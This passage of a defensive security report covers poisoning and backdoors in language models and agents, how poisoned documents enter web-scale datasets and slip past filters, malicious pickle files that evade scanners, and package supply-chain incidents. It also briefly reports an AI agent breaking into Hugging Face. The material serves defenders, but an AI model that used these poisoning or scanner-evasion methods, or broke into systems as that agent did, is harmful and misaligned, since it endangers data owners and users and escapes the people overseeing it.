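The wording of the poisoned documents made a big difference. Those that imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant obeyed the trigger achieved only 3.2% on the largest model. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance as a programmer's note about a routine fix. Such documents are also harder for a filter to spot.

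However, 0.1% of this dataset was about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. The exact figure means little, because it came from a single training run and 20 times as many poisoned documents did slightly worse. The two studies do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. But the attack's success rate rose with model size throughout, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than any tested here.

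### How the documents get in

An attacker also has to get the documents into somebody's dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

The first attack exploits datasets that contain only web addresses and captions. Many large image collections take this form because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names expire after the dataset is compiled, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads the pictures see different ones.

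They studied ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would usually buy control of at least 0.01% of the images. On the day one dataset, COYO-700M, was released, about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000 in total. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

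The second method, frontrunning, exploits predictable timing. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and publishes snapshots twice a month instead. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a known order at a steady rate, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page and edit that page just before. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

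Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used split-view poisoning and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner served advertisements.

Newer work suggests that attackers have more ways to plant text in training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can do so through public discussion interfaces, the parts of a web page where visitors post. It also presents a method for estimating whether planted text survives developers' crawling and cleaning, which earlier studies mostly ignored. DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, found material from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The material is propaganda rather than a backdoor, but DFRLab considers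 the network almost certainly an attempt to influence language models.

### What a spot check can find

Suppose 250 bad documents lie at random among 100 million, and someone reads a random sample. If N is the size of the dataset, k the number of bad documents and n the size of the sample, the chance of finding at least one is very nearly

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With a sample of 10,000 this is 1 − 0.9999^250, or about 2.5%.

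| Documents read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 22% |
| 277,000 | 50% |
| 1.19 million | 95% |

At a minute per document, reading the documents in the last row would take one person about ten working years. The table's figures also hold only if readers recognise every poisoned document they see. They would recognise a page of gibberish, but they might not recognise the programmer's notes in Hu and colleagues' experiment as poisoned.

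The lender's dataset is much smaller. A random check of 10,000 of its 200,000 messages would have about a 46% chance of including at least one of the criminal's 12. But those 12 are ordinary questions with correct labels, so the person checking would approve them.

Spot checks still work for common problems. If an annotator gets 2% of labels wrong, a sample of 200 will contain at least one mistake 98% of the time. For rare and deliberate poisoning, the lender gains more from controlling where its data comes from. Anthropic similarly says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into a training set, since an attacker who could guarantee a single page could make it longer.

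### Following one batch of messages

Data governance consists of rules about who may do what to data and the controls that enforce those rules. To see what each part does, suppose a batch of 2,000 new messages arrives from the lender's web form.

The dataset that the criminal's messages will join needs a named owner who decides who may write to it and has to act when something looks wrong. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes Google's practice and recommends starting with an inventory of all training datasets and of the tools that filter, score or enter data. It warns that data tools built in-house often lack robust security. Small sources are also easy to overlook. The chat window that the criminal used had supplied only 400 messages, so it may well have had no owner.

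The owner then classifies the batch by how much harm a leak would do and by how far to trust its contents. Grzelak and colleagues say organisations should explicitly track their level of trust in each dataset. Confidential data can be less trustworthy than public data. A leak of customers' messages would do a lot of harm, but anyone with an account can write them, whereas a regulator's published list of common scams is fairly trustworthy.

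Each account has only the access its job requires, a rule called the principle of least privilege. The program that exports messages can add files to an incoming folder but can't change or delete them. The cleaning script reads that folder and writes to another. Annotators can set labels but can't edit text, and the training job can only read.

New data waits in quarantine, a separate store that no training job can read. For web pages, the lender could wait two weeks, fetch each page again and drop any that had changed back, which would catch edits that moderators undid. For customer messages, waiting gives investigators time to find out which reports were really about fraud. Quarantine won't stop a patient attacker. For example, someone who owns a web domain can leave the bad page up until the wait ends.

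As the batch moves along, each step adds to its provenance record. With invented details, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Web form, 2 to 8 March, export script version 14 |
| Who could write to it | Anyone with a customer account |
| Size | 2,000 messages from 1,730 accounts |
| Cleaning | Script version 31 removed 112 duplicates |
| Labels | Firms A and B, instructions version 6; staff settled 41 disagreements |
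| Release | The dataset's owner, 23 March |
| Digest | SHA-256 of the finished file |

If the lender also stores the account number with each message, a simple query can show that one customer sent 12 questions about the same company, which nobody could learn by reading the messages one at a time.

The batch then becomes part of a versioned snapshot, a copy of the dataset that nobody edits. Correcting version 37 produces version 38. If a batch later turns out to be bad, the lender can look up which versions contained it and which models were trained on them. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Defenders lose this advantage if they don't keep the data.

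For each snapshot, the owner signs a manifest that lists the files with their sizes and digests. Before training, the job checks the signature, recomputes the digests and does not start if anything differs. The training configuration should also name the exact manifest to use. Otherwise an attacker could swap in last year's dataset, which still has a valid signature and may contain a poisoned batch that the lender has since removed.

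This check covers the files on disk, but it doesn't detect changes to how often training draws from each file, such as the one the criminal's accomplice made, or changes a compromised package makes to labels in memory. Malicious runtime software can also amplify poisoning that would otherwise be too weak to work, as a later section explains.

Finally, the owner sets a date for deletion. Keeping old messages helps investigators but gives a thief more to steal, and customers may have a right to have theirs removed. A sensible minimum is to keep each snapshot for as long as any model trained on it remains in use. When the lender deletes a message, it can keep the digest to show what the dataset once contained. If the message is short, however, someone could guess the text and confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the digest. The usual remedy is to hash the message together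 with a long random number, then delete the number along with the message. Deleting the message doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from it.

### Merkle trees

A plain signed list is enough for a dataset with a few hundred files. Large datasets are split into many pieces, called shards, and a list of a million SHA-256 digests takes up 32 megabytes. A machine that needs only one shard would have to fetch the whole list to check that shard.

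A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each shard, hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and carries on until one digest remains. This is called the root. With four shards and a hash function H, the calculation is:

```
h1 = H(shard 1)   h2 = H(shard 2)   h3 = H(shard 3)   h4 = H(shard 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)                     h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

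The owner signs only the root. To check whether shard 3 belongs to the signed dataset, a machine needs two other digests, h4 and h12. It computes h3 from the shard, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the shard is the one the owner recorded. A forger would have to find a different shard that leads to the same root, which means breaking the hash function.

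Each doubling of the dataset adds one digest to the proof, so a dataset of 1,048,576 (2^20) shards needs a proof of 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Updating a shard means recomputing its own digest and the 20 above it. The tree also makes it quick to find a difference between two versions of the dataset. If the roots differ, a program compares the digests of each half across the two versions, follows the half that doesn't match, and repeats, reaching a single changed shard in 20 steps.

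Before hashing, the program should put a different marker in front of shards than in front of pairs of digests. Otherwise, an attacker could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as if it were a shard.

### The May 2025 joint guidance

Many of these mechanisms appear in *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with cyber security agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May 2025 and recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the full text the next day. The guidance is not legally binding, unlike the data duties in the EU's AI Act.

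The guidance covers three areas of risk:

| Risk area | What can go wrong | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Data supply chain | Data from outside is inaccurate or poisoned, or someone changes it after it arrives | Hash the raw data, check hashes on download, sign the dataset on arrival, ask suppliers to certify it |
| Maliciously modified data | Someone poisons the data or tampers with its metadata; errors, bias and duplicates also count here | Look for anomalies, clean the data before every training run, secure the pipeline, validate metadata |
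| Data drift | Live data gradually stops resembling the training data | Monitor inputs and outputs, test data quality, retrain on current data |

The first three of its ten general practices are reliable sources with provenance tracking, hashes, and digital signatures. The rest are trusted computing infrastructure, classification with access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy-preserving techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Under its more specific instructions, whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision with a signature scheme that a quantum computer couldn't break. Provenance records should go into a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can alter them undetected. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run opens it, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database.

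The advice on web data is realistic. For lists of addresses, the guidance follows Carlini and colleagues' proposal to hash every item, and for snapshots it suggests randomising the order or freezing edits. Neither helps with an ordinary web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against. For crawls, the guidance suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if many different websites pair the two. It also advises organisations without the resources to check crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. The lender, which crawls the web for text about fraud, might reasonably collect it from a short list of regulators and banks instead.

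The guidance is weaker on distinguishing drift from an attack. It says slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to indicate drift and abrupt ones an attack. That may be true of crude sabotage, but the backdoors in experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues barely changed performance on ordinary inputs, so monitoring average accuracy wouldn't have revealed them.

### Can clean data wash the poison out?

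When there are few poisoned examples, the guidance also recommends adding more clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result is evidence against this, because using a hundred times more clean examples barely weakened the attack.

Other experiments have had different results. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a poison with no trigger. They told one model to love a particular thing, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the UK. Other models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the UK as a favourite. Training on 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, so adding clean data would have weakened it.

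*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned training data with clean data can make the poison more effective. In its experiments, a planted persona appeared most often when poisoned data made up an intermediate share of the training data. This happened only when the clean data was of the same kind as the poison. When the clean data was general instruction data, the model almost never showed the persona.

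The type of poison may explain part of the difference. If no clean document contains the trigger, nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model has learned about it. A broad preference affects many of the model's answers, so clean examples can counteract it. This wouldn't explain the results in *Homeopathic Learning*, though, and the lender can't tell in advance which kind of poison it has.

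Later training on clean data has also had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the attack succeeded over 90% of the time. Clean preference training, which shows a model better and worse answers to the same request, then deactivated the backdoor. But when Hu and colleagues applied the same kind of training, with examples from the same public collection, their agent's backdoor hardly changed (92.0% before and 91.3% after).

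The collection is about harmless behaviour in conversation, which is close to what the refusal backdoor had corrupted but has little to do with running commands on a computer. If this is the reason, clean training removes a backdoor when it happens to cover the same behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know about the backdoor can't ensure that it does.

### Hashes and filters

A hash proves only that data has not changed since someone recorded the hash. If a Wikipedia snapshot was poisoned before its publisher hashed it, the snapshot will still pass every hash check.

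Strict hash checks also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in the LAION-400M dataset with what the same addresses served about five months after its release, and found that some 175 million of roughly 408 million had noticeably changed. None of the changes they examined looked malicious, but a downloader that discarded every mismatch would have lost over 40% of the dataset.

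Filters check the data itself for unusual words, statistical outliers or labels that don't fit, and some use another language model as a judge. They are good at catching crude poison. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a language-model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stop standard attacks. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a filter for voice recordings removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never removed more than 8% of the clean data.

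Even 98% may not be enough. In that study, a few dozen poisoned recordings could make the attack work, and removing 99% of all the poisoned recordings still left 54. Similarly, a filter that caught 99% of Hu and colleagues' half a million documents would leave 5,000, twice the number that still had a faint effect.

Filters also flag clean documents by mistake. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents in a set of 100 million but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It produces about a million false alarms, or 4,000 for each poisoned document. The developer can delete everything the filter flags and lose 1% of the data, but has no practical way to find out which of the flagged documents were poisoned.

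Filters also depend on what the defender already knows, and *SAGE* (2026) groups them by this. Some rely on all the labels in the dataset being correct, which would be a mistake at a lender with a bribed annotator. Others need a set of examples verified as clean, ranging from 100 examples to 20% of the data, which for the lender would be 40,000 messages. One method's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank towards 0.5%. Filters that need neither correct labels nor a verified set have done poorly. *SAGE* cites a test of five ways to pick out clean data in a standard collection of small images. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.

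Poisoned data that looks normal is even harder to detect. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says that poisoned examples with correct labels can appear statistically harmless and evade standard anomaly detectors. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that existing filters for captioned pictures judge each example separately, although a poisoning attack works through the combined effect of many. The criminal's 12 questions are correctly labelled and also work through their combined effect.

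In the hardest test, *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, some far stronger than a real defender could manage. They gave a language-model judge a full description of the attack and its target, had another model rewrite every answer, and trained a classifier on known poisoned examples. None of these consistently stopped the attack. Questioning the trained model sometimes revealed a problem, but this worked less well when a password activated the hidden preference.

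In the main experiments, however, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and the attack planted a preference instead of a harmful action. This resembles an attack by a supplier who sells or gives away a complete fine-tuning dataset more than one by a customer who slips a few messages into a large collection. It gives the lender a reason to care who made such a dataset, even if the dataset passes every filter.

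The lender should still run filters, since they take few resources and most bad data is crude. It can apply them while a batch is in quarantine and send borderline cases to its staff. The signed manifest should also include each filter's code, threshold and list of rejected records. Someone who can change the threshold can let poisoned data through, or make the filter reject accurate fraud reports that would have trained the model correctly.

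## How are libraries and pretrained models verified, and what does verification prove?

The lender can now account for its dataset, but training will also use thousands of files of other people's code and start from another company's weights. Its engineers can't read all of the code, and nobody can read the weights, but the engineers can check where each file came from and whether it has changed since.

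Outsiders have two main ways in at this stage. They can put malicious code in a software package that the lender installs, or in a model file that runs code when someone loads it. In both cases the code can do whatever the training job's account can do, such as copying customer messages and passwords or changing labels in memory, as in the lender's fourth route. (AiSpy, an attack on the runtime, comes in the next section.)

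### How a model file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch made pickle its official model format in 2018 and that much of the industry followed.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, and loading the file runs them. One kind of instruction looks up a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. The loader needs both to rebuild any custom objects in a saved model. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so a file can also name one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run during loading, before the lender has sent the model any messages. The weights can still be normal, in which case the model then works as expected.

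Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains no executable instructions. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a text header, which lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The loader copies these into memory, and the file names no functions for it to look up or call. A bug in the loader could still create a vulnerability, but the format gives an attacker no way to specify code to run.

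Pickle is still common. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most saved models used it, and *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) calls it the most popular format for pretrained models. Hugging Face alone hosts over 2.5 million models.

Using safetensors also protects only the weights file. A model folder usually contains other files, sometimes including Python scripts that the loading library has an option to run. Pradhan and colleagues describe an existing attack in which a library reads a project's configuration file and loads a pickle file named there. The lender should therefore keep only the files it needs, refuse to run the folder's own scripts and set the loader to accept only safetensors. If a model comes only as a pickle, an engineer can load it once on an isolated machine with no network connection or passwords, and save the weights as safetensors. This conversion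 removes the code but not any backdoor in the weights.

### PyTorch, December 2022

PyTorch publishes an experimental build every night on its own download site. In 2022 this build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on the same site. An attacker registered the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository that Python's standard installer, pip, uses by default. PyTorch later explained that pip gave PyPI precedence, so people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. This kind of attack, called dependency confusion, didn't require the attacker to break into anything.

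The package contained a program that collected the user's name, the machine's settings, the keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent them in DNS queries, the look-ups that computers use to find web addresses. The program ran only if the user's own code imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

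PyTorch's team learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on 30 December, though its notice doesn't explain how. The team switched to a package with a new name and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. According to Wiz (2022), a security company, the creator of the copied package said they had no malicious intent and had deleted the stolen data. People whose keys were in that data couldn't check this, so they still needed to replace their keys.

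### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes a widely used library for recognising objects in images. Its maintainers keep the source code on GitHub and release new versions through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts automatically. An attacker proposed code changes, as anyone can, in a form that exploited an unsafe script and gave access to the build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) traces the weakness back to August, when a researcher reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but an update reintroduced it ten days later.

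The project's genuine release process then built version 8.3.41 with a hidden program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on users' machines. That version was on PyPI for about 12 hours from the evening of 4 December. The maintainers released 8.3.42 the next day, but it also contained the miner, and they withdrew it after an hour. The founder, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the malicious code seemed to have entered through the deployment workflow, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions directly to PyPI, using an old access token that nobody had revoked. Each stayed up for about eight hours.

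Users soon noticed the mining because it took so much processor time. Within three hours of the first release, somebody complained that Google's Colab computing service had blocked their account for mining, and others reported processors running at 100%. One user spotted that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code on GitHub. OSV (2024), a public database of software vulnerabilities, also records that the malicious code was in the PyPI files but not in the public repository, so even a careful review of the repository would have missed it.

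### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM, a package installed 15 to 20 million times a week, lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first malicious upload in the attack on the package to 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. Outside investigators give the same day, though some accounts give the year as 2024.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for known weaknesses. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes: the build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept permanent release passwords there. They believe a compromised Trivy read the passwords during a scan. The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM straight to PyPI.

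Both versions stole login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded a particular component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts, so it worked even on machines where nobody used LiteLLM. If it ran in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run programs under central control), it also tried to copy all the cluster's stored secrets and install a backdoor on every machine.

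The attackers had made a mistake, though. Their file started a second copy of Python, which ran the file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. This crashed the computer of an engineer at FutureSearch, who traced the cause and reported it (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026). The engineer hadn't installed LiteLLM on purpose; a code editor plugin had pulled it in.

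Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI runs the site and breaks its total down into the time before the first report and the time before it blocked the package. The maintainers advise anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to run a check. The download counts don't measure how many machines were infected, since one machine can download a package many times and version 1.82.7 often did nothing.

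### Pinning by hash

PyPI estimates from the download figures that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whichever version was newest. The standard protection is a lock file, which lists an exact version and hash for every package a project needs, including those that other packages depend on. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. The package lock among the lender's six controls is a lock file of this kind.

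A record of installed packages needs each file's hash as well as its version number. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for making such a record, saves only names and versions. With that record, the lender would have to trust whatever file a download site offered under the right name and version. A fake torchtriton with a copied version number could pass a version check, but its hash would not match the recorded one.

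FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency allowed the malicious versions. Library authors usually accept a range of versions for good reason, since two libraries that require different exact versions of the same dependency can't be installed together. Exact versions have to be locked in the finished application, which in this case is the lender's training job. The attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, because it is a packaged copy of the software with fixed versions of everything it needs.

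Build tools need pinning too, as LiteLLM's maintainers learned from Trivy, and so do models. The developer of the lender's base model can replace its files under the same name at any time, so the lender should record the exact revision it reviewed and the hash of every file in the folder.

A lock file keeps out later changes, but it can also preserve malware. If an engineer had updated the lender's lock file while the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 was the newest version, every later hash check would have passed. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore packages released within, say, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all four bad versions of Ultralytics and both of LiteLLM, but it would have protected users of the PyTorch nightly build for only the first three of the five days.

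Cooldowns work only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait. The first person to report the problem in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was an engineer who had installed it immediately. If everyone waited three days, finding such problems would fall to the researchers who scan new uploads. PyPI gets reports from these researchers, but it also receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so the lender needs a way to let those through.

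### Signing a model

A hash list works well once the lender has a copy it trusts. For a first download, it needs evidence that the files came from the developer. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool for this purpose in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, and the process then goes like this:

1. The developer's program hashes every file in the model folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer, and lists the file names with their digests.
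2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address or an automated build system. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new public key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the list with the matching private key and then discards the key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log, which works as a Merkle tree that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
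5. The lender's program hashes the files it downloaded and compares them with the list. It checks the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the identity the lender expected.

A careless user can easily get the last step wrong. Anyone with an email address can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so a program that accepts any valid signature will accept one from the criminal. The lender has to find out in advance, from somewhere other than the download page, which account the developer uses to sign releases.

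Discarding the key leaves no permanent secret in the build system for an attacker to steal, unlike at LiteLLM. The attacker would have to take over the developer's account or build process instead. The tool also supports ordinary long-lived keys, which suit a company that doesn't want any trace of its internal models in a public log.

The certificate expires within minutes, so the lender needs evidence that the signing took place while it was valid. The log entry provides this by recording the time. The log also lets the developer find signatures made in its name that it knows nothing about, but only if somebody checks for them.

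A signature is most useful against an intruder who swaps files on the hosting site. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A later company account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reported access to five customer datasets but no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets.

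Signing doesn't help if the developer is the attacker. The criminal in the lender's third route can save the backdoored base model as safetensors and sign it from a real account, and the lender's program will correctly confirm that the files are what the criminal released. An honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would also produce a valid signature that would remain valid after someone discovered the backdoor.

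### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how an artefact was made. In the most common format, in-toto, each statement identifies files by their digests and makes a claim about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim about which system ran a build, from what source code and with what settings. It also grades build systems. At level 1 a record of the build exists, and at level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At level 3 the service also prevents builds from interfering with one another and keeps the signing key away from the build scripts.

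Attestations helped investigators trace the Ultralytics attack. The project used Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a particular build workflow, and its releases carried attestations. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestations and Sigstore's log showed that the first two bad versions had come from the project's real workflow. Investigators could then focus on the source code and the build, and they found the tampered cache. The later two versions had no attestations, which suggested a stolen token.

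An installer that required attestations would have blocked the last two versions but accepted the first two, because their attestations correctly stated that Ultralytics' own workflow had built them. SLSA's third level addresses the cause by requiring that one build can't plant files in a cache that another build uses.

FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. Trusted Publishing would have made the stolen passwords useless, but an attacker can go through the workflow instead, as happened at Ultralytics. At LiteLLM, a compromised scanner was already running in the same environment as the release step. Dholakia and Jaff are adopting short-lived credentials and moving tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments. The separation seems at least as important as the credentials.

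A team can also treat training as a build and attest to it. For the lender's model, the statement would include the digests of the dataset manifest, configuration file, base model, training code and finished weights. In-toto can also link statements from successive steps, so that the dataset entering training has to match the one that left cleaning. This would detect a file swapped between the two steps, but not labels changed in memory.

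With ordinary software, a sceptic can check this kind of record against the source code. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and confirmed that they matched. Nobody can do the same for most trained models, because retraining rarely gives identical weights. The lender's attestation therefore shows what the training system recorded, and the lender has to trust that system. A later section discusses whether stronger proof of a training run is possible.

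### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now also record a machine learning model's datasets and details of its training, and SPDX has a field for hyperparameters.

An inventory like this is most useful on the day of an attack. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a company with an up-to-date inventory could search all its systems for the two affected version numbers. Companies without one had to work out where LiteLLM might be installed, which is difficult because other packages can install it as a dependency. FutureSearch counted only packages that depend on LiteLLM directly, so more packages could have pulled in the malware than its total shows.

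But a bill of materials only lists what its author declares. An inventory of LiteLLM's finished product would probably have left out Trivy, since Trivy was a build tool and not a component of the product. The problem is worse for models, because the lender can't confirm from the weights that its base model was trained on "public web text", as the developer might list it. Even an accurate description like that wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents.

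### Scanners

Hugging Face and other model-sharing sites scan uploaded files for malicious code. A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they name against a list. If the list is of forbidden functions, the scanner misses any dangerous function missing from the list. A list of permitted functions produces many false alarms, because machine learning frameworks keep adding new functions. Liu and colleagues describe a Hugging Face scanner that uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function on neither list. Most users don't have the expertise to do this.

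A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour. This catches some code that a list would miss, but it takes more computing power, and malicious code can check whether it is in a test environment and, if so, do nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners in 2025. They found 22 ways in which five common frameworks can end up loading a pickle, often from inside an archive or a compressed file, and the scanners missed 19 of them completely. They also found 133 functions in ordinary Python libraries that an attacker could use in place of the forbidden ones. Even the best scanner missed 89% of these. A third technique made the scanner crash or stop, and seven of the nine examples got past every scanner. The lender should therefore reject any file that its scanner fails to finish checking.

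Scanner developers have since improved their tools. When Pradhan and colleagues tried an example of Liu and colleagues' attack in 2026, six of eight scanners caught it. They then developed three new attacks, which they report evaded ten scanners and four model-sharing sites. The most successful had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. It hides the attacker's code behind the name of a standard Python component on the permitted list, and the scanners check only the name. The same method got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which is on by default and refuses functions outside a short list. Pradhan and colleagues believe no earlier attack had done this.

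These rates come from attacks that researchers designed to evade scanners, so they don't show what share of real malicious files gets through. Scanners will probably still catch someone who copies an old attack, and scanning takes the lender little effort. Refusing all pickle files protects the lender from far more attacks, including unpublished ones.

### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
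|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | The file is the one the lender recorded | Whether that file was safe in the first place |
| Signature | The holder of a particular account or key approved these files | Whether someone had hijacked the account, or the model had a backdoor before signing |
| Public log | The signature existed at a certain time, where its owner could see it | Whether anyone looked |
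| Build attestation | A particular system claims to have made the file from particular inputs | Whether the inputs were clean and the system was honest |
| Bill of materials | Somebody declared these components | Anything they left out or didn't know about |
| Scanner | The tool recognised no dangerous code | New tricks, and any backdoor in the weights |
| Safetensors format | The weights file can't request code | The other files in the folder, and any backdoor in the weights |

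Combining these checks makes sense for the lender because each blocks a different kind of intruder. A backdoored model can still pass all of them, so the lender also needs its name-swap test.

### Are poisoned weights a practical threat?

Some practitioners regard poisoned weights as mostly a research topic, and the incidents above support that view. Attackers used Ultralytics to mine cryptocurrency and LiteLLM to steal passwords, and neither payload altered a model. Malicious uploads to model-sharing sites look similar. Hive Security describes fake Hugging Face repositories from April 2026, which the security company HiddenLayer investigated. Their payload stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys.

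Pradhan and colleagues cite two larger searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, and the other found 14 among 12,793. Some malicious files on the site are researchers' own tests, including one in a repository called "dont_download_this".

However, both searches were for malicious code. A safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights would have counted as clean, so the searches provide almost no evidence of how common such models are. The package attacks were discovered because one kept a processor busy and the other crashed a machine, but a backdoor for Alder Supplies would have no such side effect.

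A better argument for the sceptics is that attackers have had little reason to backdoor models. A malicious package can steal passwords from any machine that installs it, and the attacker can use them immediately. A backdoor in a general-purpose model is useful only if somebody chooses that model and uses it for a task the attacker can exploit.

This argument gets weaker when models can run commands. A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted in their agents could steal passwords, as LiteLLM's malware did. It would be hard to slip enough poisoned documents for their strongest attack into someone else's training data, but a criminal who trains and publishes a model can include as many as necessary. The resulting file would contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

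The sceptics are probably right about the attacks discovered so far, but that record is poor evidence that no others exist. The lender should first lock its packages and refuse pickle files, because criminals already use packages and model files to steal passwords. Its model can only sort messages into two categories and can't run anything, so the main danger from a backdoored base model is a missed fraud. A company that gives a downloaded model access to its command line could suffer much more harm, and should also limit which commands the model can run and which passwords it can reach.

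## How can an outsider learn a model's hyperparameters?

Finding good hyperparameters can take thousands of trial runs, which an outsider who obtains the values can skip. Researchers have calculated hyperparameters from trained models and have used malicious software to extract them during training. But a thief may need only a login to the system where engineers record their experiments.

### What the settings are worth

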